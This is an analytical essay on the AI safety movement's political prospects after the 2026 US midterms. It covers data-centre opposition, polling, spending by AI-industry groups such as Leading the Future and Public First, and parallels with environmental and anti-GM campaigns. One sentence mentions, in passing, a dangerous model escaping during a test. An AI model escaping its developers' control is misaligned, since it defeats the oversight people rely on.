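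This fits Harrison's 2023 advice to AI campaigners to talk about injustice instead of probabilities. He argued that anger at somebody in particular moves people more than a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Opponents of GM crops could direct their anger at Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan", and opponents of data centres can point to a tax break with a known cost.

It is less clear that refusing data centres slows AI much. Analysts quoted in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* expect that some projects will simply move to other states. Even a complete stop in Texas might not buy much time. The state has about 27 per cent of planned American capacity, by Wells Fargo's estimate. Suppose that companies built none of it anywhere, so that developers had only 73 per cent of the computing power they had planned. If better methods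 kept cutting the computing a model needs threefold each year, developers would make up the shortfall in

log (1 ÷ 0.73) ÷ log 3 = 0.29 years

or about three and a half months. If half of the Texan projects moved elsewhere, it would take about seven weeks. Developers could also protect their training runs and let customers bear the shortage. Bans in many states at once would have a larger effect, but so far most of the restrictions are local or temporary.

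### What voters say and what they vote on

Polls show that most Americans are worried about AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In NBC's November exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. When asked about a new data centre in their own community, 76 per cent were opposed. People often object to construction near their homes that they would accept elsewhere, so this figure probably overstates their opposition to AI.

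Polls on superintelligence are harder to interpret. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of Americans said that developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until it is proved safe and controllable. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who only want the technology to be safe, which few people would object to.

The polls also don't make clear how much the issue matters to voters. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent of respondents to the NBC poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Some other reports say the question also covered AI. But a voter can call any number of issues major. When the AP Voter Poll asked for the single most important issue, about four in ten chose the economy. In Wisconsin,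 where opposition to data centres was strong, they still ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

One investment strategist seems to have exaggerated in calling the elections "more like a referendum on AI than a referendum on Trump". Petrol cost $4.11 a gallon on election day, a record for the date, and about eight in ten voters said inflation had caused their household hardship. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, yet predominantly voted for Republican candidates. Similarly, 72 per cent of Americans supported the nuclear freeze a year before they re-elected Reagan. The August survey did find that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after allowing for party and ideology, but the same people may have disliked both data centres and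 the government for reasons the survey did not measure.

### Two war chests

Money from the AI industry went to both sides. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, received money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, among others. Public First, which wants stricter rules, got about half of its money from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

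| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The win rates are weak evidence of public opinion because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* explains, and both groups stayed out of most contested races in November. The clearest test was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

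That victory cost the group money, because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. Staff pressure thus affected campaign money as well as the open letter on pacing. The group also could not be sure that candidates it backed would support its donors' positions. It spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

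Public First's funding from Anthropic creates a different problem for the movement. Anthropic wants rules for frontier AI but also sells it, so a campaign that depends on its money will find it awkward to demand a ban and may find it hard to oppose rules that favor Anthropic over its rivals. But few other donors could have matched the industry's spending. Blocking a law is also cheaper than passing one, since opponents need only 41 senators or the president.

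### Can caution sell like green products?

Suleyman compares the movement he wants with the public demand that led companies to make greener products. Waging Nonviolence (2025) also draws on environmentalism, pointing out that climate activists want clean energy rather than no energy, so an AI safety movement need not reject AI. Consumer pressure also helped protect the ozone layer. Friends of the Earth urged shoppers to boycott products containing CFCs, and the British aerosol industry dropped its opposition to limits, although the prospect of selling substitutes may have influenced chemical companies more.

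Green shopping works when customers can recognise the better product, when it does roughly the same job as the alternatives, and when each purchase slightly reduces the harm. AI could meet the first two conditions, since the Future of Life Institute already publishes an index of companies' safety practices and several companies sell similar chatbots.

The third condition is the difficult one. If 90 per cent of shoppers stop buying spray cans with CFCs, about 90 per cent of that pollution disappears. But even if 90 per cent of customers choose the most careful AI company, a careless rival can still build a dangerous model with investors' money and never sell it. Demand for safer products should therefore help most with harms that come from the product itself, such as a chatbot that gives a child dangerous advice, and can do much less about a model that escapes during a test. Large customers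 such as banks and government departments have more power, because they could require outside audits of the developer in their contracts, but this affects only developers that want those contracts.

### Daily users, scattered harms and many aims

People who use AI every day may not want to restrain it. European shoppers could reject GM food without missing it, whereas AI already helps many people with their work. Harrison replies that a pause on training new models would leave today's models in place, and he cites a YouGov poll in which frequent users were more worried than others. This is a good reply to the concern about losing current tools, but a long pause would also deprive people of future benefits, such as new medicines, and the industry would certainly use that as an argument against it.

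The harms of AI are also spread thinly or lie in the future, while its profits go to a few companies that can afford to defend them. This usually favours the companies, because people rarely organise over a small or distant loss. A data centre concentrates some of these harms in one place. Its neighbours can see the building, read their electricity bills and attend a council meeting, which may explain why they have won far more votes than people who fear that AI will cause human extinction.

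But a developer can satisfy the neighbours without making AI any safer. Amy Acton, Ohio's next governor, would let companies build data centres if they paid all their own utility costs, used union labour and chose old industrial sites. Meeting these conditions could end much of the local opposition without restricting what AI the companies train there.

The people who worry about AI itself also want different things. PauseAI wants a pause, ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, and Public First wants stricter rules for an industry it hopes will succeed. Some groups that campaign against biased algorithms distrust the idea of extinction risk. One of them, the Algorithmic Justice League, has called it "corporate-funded junk science". Diversity helped the campaign against GM crops because farmers, churches and environmentalists could all refuse the same food. The nuclear freeze campaign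 had a single demand, short enough to print on a ballot paper. The AI movement has shared demands of this kind against data centres, but has not yet agreed on one for the models that companies train in them.
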